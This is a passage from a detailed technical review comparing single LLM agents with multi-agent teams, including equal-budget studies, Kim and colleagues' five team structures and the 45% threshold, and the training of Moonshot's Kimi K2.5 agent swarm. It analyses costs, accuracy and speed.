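Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent's and the sequential team's answers to each of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72.

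The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. That breadth helped on the 72 questions that only the team got right, but elsewhere the team drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning and then dropped it. The inequality would lead us to expect this kind of loss, but the single agent also dropped a correct answer in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

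### The exception for damaged context

To test when a team outperforms a single agent, the researchers damaged Qwen3-30B's reasoning text before the model answered. With undamaged text and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 26.0% on MuSiQue and the sequential team scored 22.9%. When the researchers replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3% and the team 21.7%. At 70%, the team was ahead, with 22.5% to the single agent's 20.0%. The team had a smaller lead when they blanked out 70% of the text instead, and no lead when they deleted 70%.

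Random replacement hardly changed the team's score. The researchers corrupted each worker's private reasoning but not the short result it passed on, so the team had an intact result after every step, which may explain the small effect. A single agent that wrote down its intermediate results might gain some of the same protection.

These experiments don't test contexts that have grown too long, which is the condition that matters most for long tasks. The reasoning texts were around 1,000 tokens long. One test came closest to the clutter of a long search by adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Even with 30 such sentences, the single agent stayed ahead, 25.6% to 23.3%.

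### From short questions to long tasks with tools

The inequality applies to a long task only if the single agent has read everything the team has read. In a web search, the subagents fetch pages that the lead never reads, so their messages are not a function of the lead's context and can add new information to it. The fair comparison is with a single agent that fetches the same pages itself. The inequality does apply to that agent, provided the pages fit in its context window and it uses them well.

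If each of the 70 companies in the board question requires three web pages of 2,500 tokens, Anthropic's estimate for an average page, the total is 525,000 tokens. That is more than twice the context window of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, but about half of today's largest. The pages would now fit in one window, so the original reason for splitting this question has mostly gone. A team might still be more accurate because each agent would work with a shorter context.

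Tran and Kiela also count only thinking tokens. Most tokens in an agent's long task are input, and their test doesn't count the tokens a team uses when its workers reread the same material. It also doesn't measure time, and saving time is much of what Anthropic's customers get for the extra tokens. On balance, their result is good evidence that splitting up the reasoning brings little or nothing on a short problem that fits comfortably in one context. It is much weaker evidence about tasks in which most of the work is finding information. Kim and colleagues matched budgets on tasks with tools and found that the result depended heavily on the task.

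### Do stronger models need teams less?

Several studies in 2023 reported clear gains from teams. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran three of those teams on Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*. The last column for each model shows the share of the single model's errors that the team removed, calculated from the researchers' scores.

| Team and test | Original model: single → team | Errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: single → team | Errors removed |
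|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (short programs) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 6% |
| Debate on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 35% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 13% |

The gain in percentage points had to shrink because the single model already scores 94%, but the share of errors removed also fell. The low 67% baseline in the MetaGPT row makes this drop look larger than it is. If the baseline is instead the 81.2% that Hong and colleagues measured for GPT-4 alone, the original team of agents removed about 35% of the errors, hardly more than with the newer model.

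On GSM8K, the debate used 35 times as many input tokens and 13 times as many output tokens as a single call. On most of the coding tests, the teams used 4 to 15 times as many input tokens. The baseline inflates these ratios because it was again a model that typically answered once, from a prompt of one or two hundred tokens.

Gao and colleagues explain the failures by where they occur. Sometimes one step is too hard for the model, and dividing up the other steps doesn't help. The single agent and the team had the same outcome on roughly 80% of examples. Sometimes an agent receives too much information from the other agents, as when a reviewer listed so many unlikely cases that the programmer broke a working solution. Correct results are also sometimes lost between agents. In one debate over a competition problem, a solver found the right answer, 55, but the summarizer reported only that the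 solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver answered 28.

The clearest exception was AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The debating team solved 38.3% of the problems, compared with 25.0% for the single model, but used 20 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues didn't give the single model that many tokens, so the larger budget could explain this gap too.

Their own proposal is to try one agent first and call in the team only if a check rejects its answer. This solved 94.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 93.3% for the team alone, and used about a third of the team's tokens. It used 88% fewer tokens than the team on GSM8K, where the first answer was nearly always right, but only 3% fewer on the hardest coding test. The accuracy is probably overstated, because it depends on a check that reliably recognizes correct answers. Tests can do that for a short program, but nobody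 has such a check for an open research question. A single agent might also have improved if given a second attempt after a failed check.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised many of the company's customers to use fewer subagents. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the kind of system Anthropic has in mind, in which an orchestrator directs separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each built by a different department. Details get lost at every handoff, departments build subagents that overlap, and each department tunes its own part while nobody measures the overall result.

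Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads tools and packages of instructions, called skills, when it needs them. If a customer wants to return a damaged lamp and correct the invoice, the agent loads the returns skill and then the invoicing skill, and keeps the whole conversation in its context. With subagents, the orchestrator would have to summarize the case twice. Loading skills as needed also avoids the older solution of putting every department's rules into one huge prompt, where they start to contradict one another.

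Cornelißen reports that in Anthropic's customer projects, this arrangement often gave better results than either alternative and was usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured it at about twice the speed of its earlier team. Because the customers are anonymous and the report is based on a vendor's experience, it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The cost claim is consistent with today's steep discounts for cached input.

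The advice doesn't contradict the 2025 research system. Subagents for invoices and returns divide the work by role, and one customer's case may need all of them in turn, whereas the companies in the board question are independent. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's general rule as building a strong single agent first and finding out where it fails. A team is then worth adding if the agent's context fills up with irrelevant material, if the task needs real specialization, or if parts of the task can run in parallel.

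## A controlled comparison of five team structures

Designers who follow Anthropic's advice to start with one agent and see where it fails must still find out by trial and error which tasks suit a team. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, looked for a rule to predict this. They ran a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on the same tasks, with the same tools and prompts. The tasks required an agent to search, edit files or change things in a simulated world, and to react to what happened, whereas the equal-budget tests by Tran and Kiela used questions that a model can answer from memory.

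A configuration in this study is one model in one structure on one benchmark. The first version, from December 2025, covers 180 configurations, using nine models, five structures and four benchmarks. The 2026 revision adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

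### What each structure costs in model calls

Four quantities determine the number of model calls. Each agent may take at most k steps in one stretch of work, and n agents do the work. In a team with a lead, the lead assigns work in r rounds. In a team of peers, the agents debate for d rounds. O(nk) means that the number of calls grows in proportion to n times k, ignoring constant factors.

A single agent that takes up to k steps makes O(k) model calls, and an independent team of n such agents makes O(nk). In a centralized team, n workers can each take k steps in each of r rounds, which requires O(rnk) calls, plus a smaller number by the lead. A decentralized team makes O(dnk) calls, because every agent works again in each of d rounds of debate. A hybrid team makes as many calls as a centralized one, plus those for messages between workers.

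The table shows the limits Kim and colleagues set for three-worker teams and the averages they measured on the four original benchmarks. A turn is one exchange in which the model reasons and responds.

| Structure | Model calls | Limit on steps | Average turns | Coordination overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | O(k) | 10 | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | O(nk) | – | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
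| Decentralized | O(dnk) | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | O(rnk) | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, plus the lead's | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | O(rnk), plus peer messages | – | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, a decentralized team took 3.6 times as many turns as one agent and succeeded about one percentage point more often. The hybrid team took six times as many turns and did slightly worse.

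These teams may not have saved time either. Kim and colleagues give the sequential depth of a centralized team as r, which counts each round as one step, but a worker's steps within a round also happen one after another. If all five rounds run to their limit and the lead makes one call per round, 15 worker steps and 5 lead calls must happen in sequence. That total of 20 is twice the single agent's limit of 10. The average turn counts also suggest that the teams saved no time. Even if three workers split the 27.7 turns evenly, at least nine would have to happen in sequence, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. A team could still finish sooner if its turns were much shorter.

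### How a 285% overhead can fit a matched budget

The overheads of 58% to 515% measure extra turns. Kim and colleagues describe them as extra tokens, but the percentages follow exactly from the number of turns. For example, 27.7 turns is 285% more than 7.2. The overheads are therefore consistent with the researchers' statement that all five structures had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

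If a team takes more turns on the same number of reasoning tokens, each turn has to be shorter. With 4,800 tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn, a centralized team 173 and a hybrid team 108. According to the researchers, teams fail on some tasks because coordination uses so many tokens that too few remain for thinking about the task.

Teams that use the same number of reasoning tokens can still cost different amounts to run, because agents also reread a prompt on every turn. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 3,000 tokens, the single agent rereads about 22,000 tokens of them over a trial, the centralized team 83,000 and the hybrid team 133,000, not counting their history.

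The budgets also appear to have been unequal. The researchers say they matched the maximum number of steps by giving the single agent proportionally more, but the settings they list allow it only 10, compared with 27 for a decentralized team and 45 for the workers in a centralized one. They also report successes per 1,000 tokens, which fall from 67.7 for the single agent to 21.5 for the centralized team and 13.6 for the hybrid. Since the success rates are nearly the same, these figures imply that the centralized team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the hybrid team nearly five times.

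If the teams did use more computation, that strengthens the finding that they brought no gain on average. It also makes their successes harder to interpret, because a single agent limited to 10 steps might have done better with 30.

### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives success rates averaged over the models tested. The percentages in parentheses are changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The last two rows are averages of the results that Kim and colleagues list for each of nine models.

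| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 50 | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over several websites) | 100 | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench (office jobs such as email and calendars) | 100 | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.7%) | Independent, 56% (−11%) |
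| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 20 | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 20 | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19%) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual results were close to that, and they ranged from −70% to +80.8%. Teams made large gains only on the financial questions, and PlanCraft was the only benchmark where every team did much worse than the single agent. On the other four benchmarks, the best team was within three or four percentage points of the single agent.

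The financial result also shows most clearly what the messages contributed. Three agents that never communicated raised success by 20 points, about 70% of the 28-point gain from a centralized team. The lead agent and its messages therefore account for at most the other eight points, and the centralized team took more than twice as many turns as the three independent agents.

On three of the other benchmarks, the independent team did much worse than the teams that communicated. But this team is a poor test of working without messages, because its aggregator joins the agents' results without comparing them. A vote, or one call to pick the best answer, might have reduced the difference without any discussion. On Terminal-Bench, the independent team did slightly better than all the others even without a vote or selection step.

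### Splitting a crafting plan and splitting a financial question

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes with one trace, or record of a run, from each benchmark. The PlanCraft trace is from the stone wall task described earlier, which takes a single agent three turns.

In the centralized team, the lead splits the task among three workers, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting. This takes at least five calls: one for the lead to divide the task, three for the workers and one for the lead to read their reports. The crafting worker also needs the recipe, so it can either look it up itself, which makes the recipe worker redundant, or wait for the lead to pass it on in the next round.

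Longer crafting plans aren't much easier to divide. Each action uses up materials and changes which actions are possible next, so a plan that one worker makes from an outdated inventory may be impossible by the time another tries to carry it out.

The question in the financial trace concerns a merger. A single agent searches the news, then the companies' official filings, and continues one step at a time for about seven turns without covering any source in depth. The centralized team splits the question by source and topic. One worker takes news and regulation, another reads the filings, and a third assesses the effect on the companies' operations. The lead combines the three reports. No worker needs another's findings to begin, and one worker's reading doesn't change what the others will find.

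This trace shows why the work divides well, but not that it requires a team. The single agent was limited to 10 steps on questions that take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes. If it reached that limit with useful sources still unread, the team's advantage came partly from having more steps. Rerunning the single agent with a limit of 30 or 45 steps would settle this.

The researchers also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 to measure how hard it is to divide, and they suggest that teams help below about 0.40. Teams had their best results on the financial questions, which score 0.407, and their worst on PlanCraft, which scores almost the same at 0.419. They didn't help on SWE-bench, even though it scores only 0.255. The score is also partly based on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict that loss. The traces are a better guide. A designer can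 list the proposed parts of a task and check whether each could start without the results of the others.

### The threshold near 45%

The study's best-known rule is that more agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results of all the configurations. In the first version, the part of the equation that concerns team size is

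(0.063 − 0.408·P) · log(1 + n),

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale, on which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Adding agents raises predicted success when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. The bracket is zero at P = 0.063/0.408 = 0.154, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. A value of 0.154 should lie slightly above the average, and the average single-agent score was 46.6%, so 45% is an approximate figure.

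One reason to expect a result like this is that if a single agent already solves 80% of the tasks, a team can gain at most 20 percentage points but can lose up to 80 by passing on mistakes or running out of budget.

The results on the two added benchmarks fit the rule well. On each benchmark, each model working alone was compared with four teams. Where the single agent scored above 45%, the team did worse in 30 of 32 comparisons, tied in one and did better in one. Where it scored below 45% on SWE-bench, the team did better in 11 of 12. GPT-5 nano, for example, solved 5% of SWE-bench tasks alone and 25% to 35% in teams. Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 70% alone, solved 30% to 55% in teams. The results below 45% were less clear on Terminal-Bench, where teams did better in 12 comparisons, tied in 6 and did worse in 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, and all four of its teams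 did worse.

With only 20 tasks, however, each task changes a score by five points. The researchers' 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's score of 70% runs from 50% to 90%. The 32 comparisons above the threshold also depend on only eight single-agent scores. If one of those scores is too high by luck, all four teams compared with it look worse than they are, and if it is too low, they look better. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if teams made no difference.

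The rule has exceptions among the larger benchmarks, too. On Workbench, a single agent solved 62.9% of tasks, and the decentralized team still solved more. On BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent solved only 31.8%, and the centralized team's score was nearly the same.

The exact position of the threshold depends on the choice of tasks. Teams had almost no effect on average, so a straight line relating the gain from a team to the single agent's score must cross zero near the sample's average score. Harder or easier benchmarks would probably have moved the threshold.

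The statistical support is also weaker than the revision suggests. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so Kim and colleagues repeated their significance tests with each benchmark treated as a cluster. They call the threshold their most robust finding, citing a p-value of 0.004 from this test and 0.018 after correcting for 19 predictors. In their tables, those values belong to the single-agent score as a predictor on its own, and configurations would be expected to score differently on tasks that are easy for one agent. The claim about teams depends on how the single-agent score interacts with the number of agents. That interaction has a p-value of 0.105 in the clustered test, and it is not significant after the correction for 19 predictors either.

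The 45% rule is still useful as a reason to measure the single agent first. If that agent already succeeds on most tasks, the designer needs evidence that a team would do better. But the rule isn't reliable enough to rule out a team when the single agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, or to recommend one when it succeeds on 40%, especially when the designer can see directly whether the parts of the task depend on one another.

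### What the equation can predict

The full equation combines 19 predictors, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the overhead and the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues cross-validated it by repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in success rates that it accounted for, was 0.373, so nearly two-thirds remained unexplained. Replacing the general measure of capability with one based more closely on agent tasks raised R² to 0.413.

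Even these figures may overstate how well the equation predicts success. One predictor, efficiency, is a structure's success rate divided by its relative number of turns, so the equation uses information about success to predict success. A designer would also have to run the team before knowing its efficiency.

A more frequently quoted result is that the equation picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the configurations it had not been fitted to. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and in the first version, a rule based only on the model's capability was right 54% of the time. Picking the best structure is easier than predicting a score, because an equation can be wrong about every score and still rank the structures correctly.

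In a Google blog post from January 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote that their equation finds the best structure "for 87% of unseen tasks". This overstates the result, because the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as those used to fit the equation. An equation fitted to some models' poor team results on PlanCraft could predict poor team results for another model on PlanCraft. When the researchers left out an entire benchmark, its success rates were hard to predict.

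The equation predicted results less accurately for newer models. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. Because all three have the same capability score, the equation predicted for each that the hybrid team would score highest, at 56%.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
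| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The hybrid team was not the best for any of them. With GPT-5.2, a designer who followed the equation would have chosen the structure with the highest overhead and scored six points below a single agent. The researchers attribute the error partly to using the equation outside the range of capability it was fitted to, and any model released since then would be even further outside that range.

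Both Gemini models scored 14 points higher with their best team than with a single agent. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, but teams were still useful with stronger models on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 had the highest single-agent score and the smallest gain, which is consistent with the threshold.

### Errors that spread between agents

Another widely repeated figure is that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams. Kim and colleagues believe a lead agent catches mistakes before they reach the final answer.

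The revision describes the 17.2 figure as trace-level amplification, meaning that it concerns errors in the record of the agents' work, many of which never affected the outcome. It can't refer to wrong final answers, because single agents failed on 53% of the tasks in the first version and independent teams on 63%, a ratio of 1.2. Error amplification also wasn't a significant predictor of success in the revised regression. Its interaction with the single agent's score had a p-value of 0.030 in the clustered test, but wasn't significant after correction for 19 predictors.

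The researchers sorted errors into categories that build on the failure taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. Agents forgot facts established earlier in the task at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% when working alone and 8.3% in centralized teams, where a lead combines the findings. But teams also make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or assigning the same work twice. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers get information from both the lead and one another. This is a reason to avoid the hybrid structure, in addition to its cost.

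### What changed in the revision

The revision weakens several of the first version's claims. The cross-validated R² fell from 0.513 to 0.373. The first version presented its equation as universal, while the revision treats predictors that vary mainly between benchmarks as descriptive patterns.

The claim about tools also became much weaker. The strongest effect in the first version was that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, with a coefficient of −0.330. In the revision, the coefficient is −0.096, with a p-value of 0.205 in the clustered test. The original calculation was also questionable because, for a task with 16 tools, it gave the single agent a penalty of 2.46 and the hybrid team a penalty of 0.39, the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

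The average effect of a team was −3.5% in the first version and −0.3% in the later one. The minus sign in the first figure was probably a misprint, because the uncertainty interval printed with it, −18.6% to +25.7%, is centered at about +3.5%. If so, adding two coding benchmarks on which teams mostly lost lowered the average from a small gain to about zero.

In the first version, a centralized team with the weak Claude Sonnet 3.7 as lead and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as workers scored 42% on BrowseComp-Plus, ten points above a team made up entirely of Sonnet 4.5. The revision puts the all-Sonnet 4.5 team at 43%, so the mixed team's advantage also disappears.

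The other mixed centralized teams did worse than all-strong teams, often by a wide margin. A team of GPT-5 agents scored 34%. A team with GPT-5 as the lead and GPT-5 nano as the workers scored 19%, and one with the roles reversed scored 21%. In all three model families, teams scored two to five points higher with the stronger model as the workers than with it as the lead, but with only 100 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. Anthropic's 2025 research system used the stronger model as the lead.

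Decentralized teams tolerated weaker members much better. Two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano agent scored 56%, and one GPT-5 agent with two nano agents scored 51%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents. A designer could therefore save money by replacing some peers with a cheaper model, at least on questions of this kind. A peer can ignore a bad suggestion, while a lead with weak workers has to rely on their reports.

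The study's code, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026), has been public since May 2026, so researchers can repeat the experiments with current models or a higher limit for the single agent.

### How many agents a fixed budget can support

Kim and colleagues also conclude that effective teams have no more than three or four agents. They fitted the number of turns T to the team size n and found

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

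The exponent is greater than 1, so the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and, if extended to eight agents, 109 turns. Dividing the 4,800 reasoning tokens among 109 turns would leave about 44 tokens, or roughly 33 words, for each.

The ceiling thus results largely from the small budget. It is little guide to how a team would perform if its budget grew with the number of agents, as it normally does in commercial use. In the researchers' own tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralized team peaked with fewer, and its centralized team gained little beyond five.

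*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher number for a different task, building web applications. The tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose. Beyond that size, each added agent increased both the average use and the total, presumably because all the agents had more coordinating to do. Eight is not necessarily the team size that uses the fewest tokens overall, since eight agents can use fewer tokens each than four but more in total.

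### Passing on the full history

Mihyang Kim's *Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a smaller study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares structures on a single task with three dependent stages. Kim tested four models working alone and four kinds of team in 132 trials. The agents had full information about the task in half of the conditions and started with none in the others.

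A team of mid-tier models needed about as many rounds as one premium model but used five times as many tokens, so the team is cheaper only if its price per token is less than a fifth of the premium model's. A badly chosen structure used 55 times as many tokens as the best baseline. Differences between structures were larger than differences between models.

The best structure also depended on how much information the agents had. A pipeline of specialized roles did best when they had full information, but agents that reviewed one another's work did better when they had none. This makes sense when each stage depends on the one before, because if the first agent in a pipeline guesses wrong about something it wasn't told, every later agent builds on the guess, whereas a reviewer has a chance to question it.

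The largest effect came from changing what one agent passed to the next. Teams succeeded in 50% of trials when agents received a shortened history of the earlier work, and in all trials when they received the full history (p < 0.001). Each combination of the eight configurations and two conditions had only about eight trials, all on one kind of task. But unlike the larger study, this experiment changed the handoff itself, and the result supports Cognition's early advice to share full traces, though this gives every agent more to read.

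## Kimi's agent swarm and other teams trained to delegate

Kim and colleagues tried to predict which team structure suits a task. A model could also learn to make that choice itself. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a written prompt told the lead agent how many subagents to create. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that such instructions wouldn't last. It compared them to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until companies trained models to reason without it. It argued that models would instead learn by trial and error how to delegate, including what to do when helpers interfere with each other. Epoch AI expected major announcements of such models within a year or two.

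In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the orchestrator was trained to delegate.

### How the orchestrator learns

The orchestrator can search, browse and run code like any other agent. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a set of instructions, and another that gives a subagent a task. Subagents can work at the same time, and each sends the orchestrator a single message when it finishes. In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 videos with 24 hours of footage from a video game and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one for each video, and read some of the files they wrote. It then created nine more to extract short clips, and built the page.

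Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. The training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their reports like any other tool result.

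Moonshot froze the subagents because a team's score is weak evidence of how well each member did. If ten subagents contribute to a correct answer, one of them may still have done poor work, and rewarding all ten would reinforce its mistakes. Training all the agents together was also likely to be unstable. To save computation, Moonshot started with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

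The orchestrator's reward for an attempt y at a task x is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The last term, r_perf, scores the result. On its own it can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator comes to do everything itself and gets no practice delegating. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. But this can cause the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The middle term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

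An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of trained orchestration, but adds that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce it.

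### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can run, and it counts only the steps on the critical path. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes Mₜ steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents, of which subagent i takes Sₜ,ᵢ steps. Then

critical steps = Σₜ (Mₜ + maxᵢ Sₜ,ᵢ).

Each stage therefore counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of its slowest subagent.

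Suppose one agent needs ten steps to research each of four companies and one more to write the answer, for a total of 41. An orchestrator could use one step to start four subagents, one for each company. Each subagent needs extra steps to understand its task, so they take 12, 12, 13 and 18 steps. The orchestrator then writes the answer in one step. Critical steps count only the slowest subagent, so there are 1 + 18 + 1 = 20, about half of the single agent's 41. The total across all agents is 57, or 39% more than the single agent took. The table also shows two variations. In one, two subagents share the slowest job and take ten steps each. In the other, the orchestrator starts four unnecessary subagents that repeat the others' searches, taking 12 steps each.

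| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41 | 41 |
| Four subagents | 20 | 57 |
| Five subagents, slowest job shared | 15 | 59 |
| Eight subagents, four of them unnecessary | 20 | 105 |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, all three teams would finish, while the single agent would run out of steps first. The measure rightly rewards an even division of the work, but the four unnecessary subagents nearly double the total without adding any critical steps. As Moonshot points out, extra subagents gain the orchestrator little under this measure, but they also lose it nothing. Moonshot's general training recipe includes a reward for using fewer tokens, but the swarm's formula has no such term.

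The training tasks also favored delegation. Moonshot made them too long for one agent to finish within the limits, for example by requiring it to search many independent sources or download many files. The tasks included no instruction to work in parallel, yet both the model's accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training. This is good evidence that the orchestrator learned to split tasks that are well suited to it, but weak evidence about whether it would leave a task like the Minecraft stone wall to one agent.

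The orchestrator also still gets written instructions to run agents in parallel. The description of the tool for assigning tasks says to launch several agents at once "whenever possible". In the video demonstration, the orchestrator's reasoning refers to a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos. Its printed assignment for one clip includes the exact command to run, so the orchestrator could have run it itself.

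### Scores against the same model alone

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an internal benchmark. In WideSearch, agents collect large sets of facts and are scored by F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of wanted items that the agent found. The internal benchmark consists of tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

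| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp, clearing full contexts | 74.9% | – | – |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 76.2% |
| Internal benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% | 45.8% |

Moonshot emphasizes the gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but most of it doesn't require a team. In the first row, the single agent failed any question that overfilled its context window of 256,000 tokens. When Moonshot let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's gain to 3.5 points. The single agent couldn't discard its history on the other two benchmarks, so some of the swarm's lead there may also come from the context limit. Moonshot also designed the internal benchmark's tasks to reward splitting the work.

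The comparison also gave the swarm a much larger budget. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so even five subagents could make 500 tool calls in five separate contexts. *Kimi K2.5* reports average output tokens for single-model reasoning tests, such as 25,000 for a mathematics competition, but no token totals for the swarm, so the swarm's effect on cost is unknown.

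The other missing comparison is between this orchestrator and an untrained one with the same tools. The published scores compare a trained team with one agent, so they don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having a team.

### How much time the swarm saves

The evidence on speed is better. Moonshot measured how long each setup took to reach a given F1 score on WideSearch. The swarm was 3 times faster than the single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times faster at 70%. Moonshot describes the swarm's time as nearly constant, but it rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 units between those targets, while the single agent's rose from 1.8 to over 7. The 4.5-fold speedup is well above the limit of about 2.7 that Park and colleagues' dependency measurements implied for long coding sessions. This makes sense because searches for separate facts rarely have to wait for one another.

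It isn't entirely clear whether Moonshot measured time or steps. The technical report gives the saving in execution time, but the announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, describes the same range of 3 to 4.5 as a reduction in critical steps. The two measures can differ because some steps take longer than others and many simultaneous requests may slow one another down. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests, which would be a speedup of 5, close to the highest WideSearch figure.

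*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time they saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes the gap between parallelism and speedup to waiting and repeated work. Moonshot's critical-steps limit penalizes waiting for a slow subagent but, as the example shows, not repeated work that runs alongside something slower.

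### What changed in K2.6 and K3

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised K2.5's limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. The Decoder reports 4,000 steps for each subagent, but Moonshot gives that number for the whole task. If all 300 subagents took part, each would have about 13 steps on average, slightly fewer than the 15 available to each of K2.5's 100. The larger swarm is therefore suited to many short tasks rather than a few long ones.

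K2.6 also recovers automatically when a subagent stalls, and it can bring agents built on other models into the team. A guide by Verdent, a software vendor, warns that customers can't inspect or adjust the recovery rules, which they could do in a system they had built themselves. The guide gives the swarm's BrowseComp score as 86.3%, up from 78.4% for K2.5. The Decoder lists 83.2% for K2.6 without mentioning the swarm. If that is the score of a single agent, the swarm adds 3.1 points, about as much as it added to K2.5 once the single agent could clear its context. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* advertises a speedup of about 4.5 times over one agent, which was the top of the range for K2.5.

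Moonshot AI's next model, *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% but doesn't specify whether one agent or a swarm achieved it. Moonshot trained K3 on contexts of a million tokens, four times K2.5's window, so a single agent can read much more before it needs other agents.

### Training only the planner

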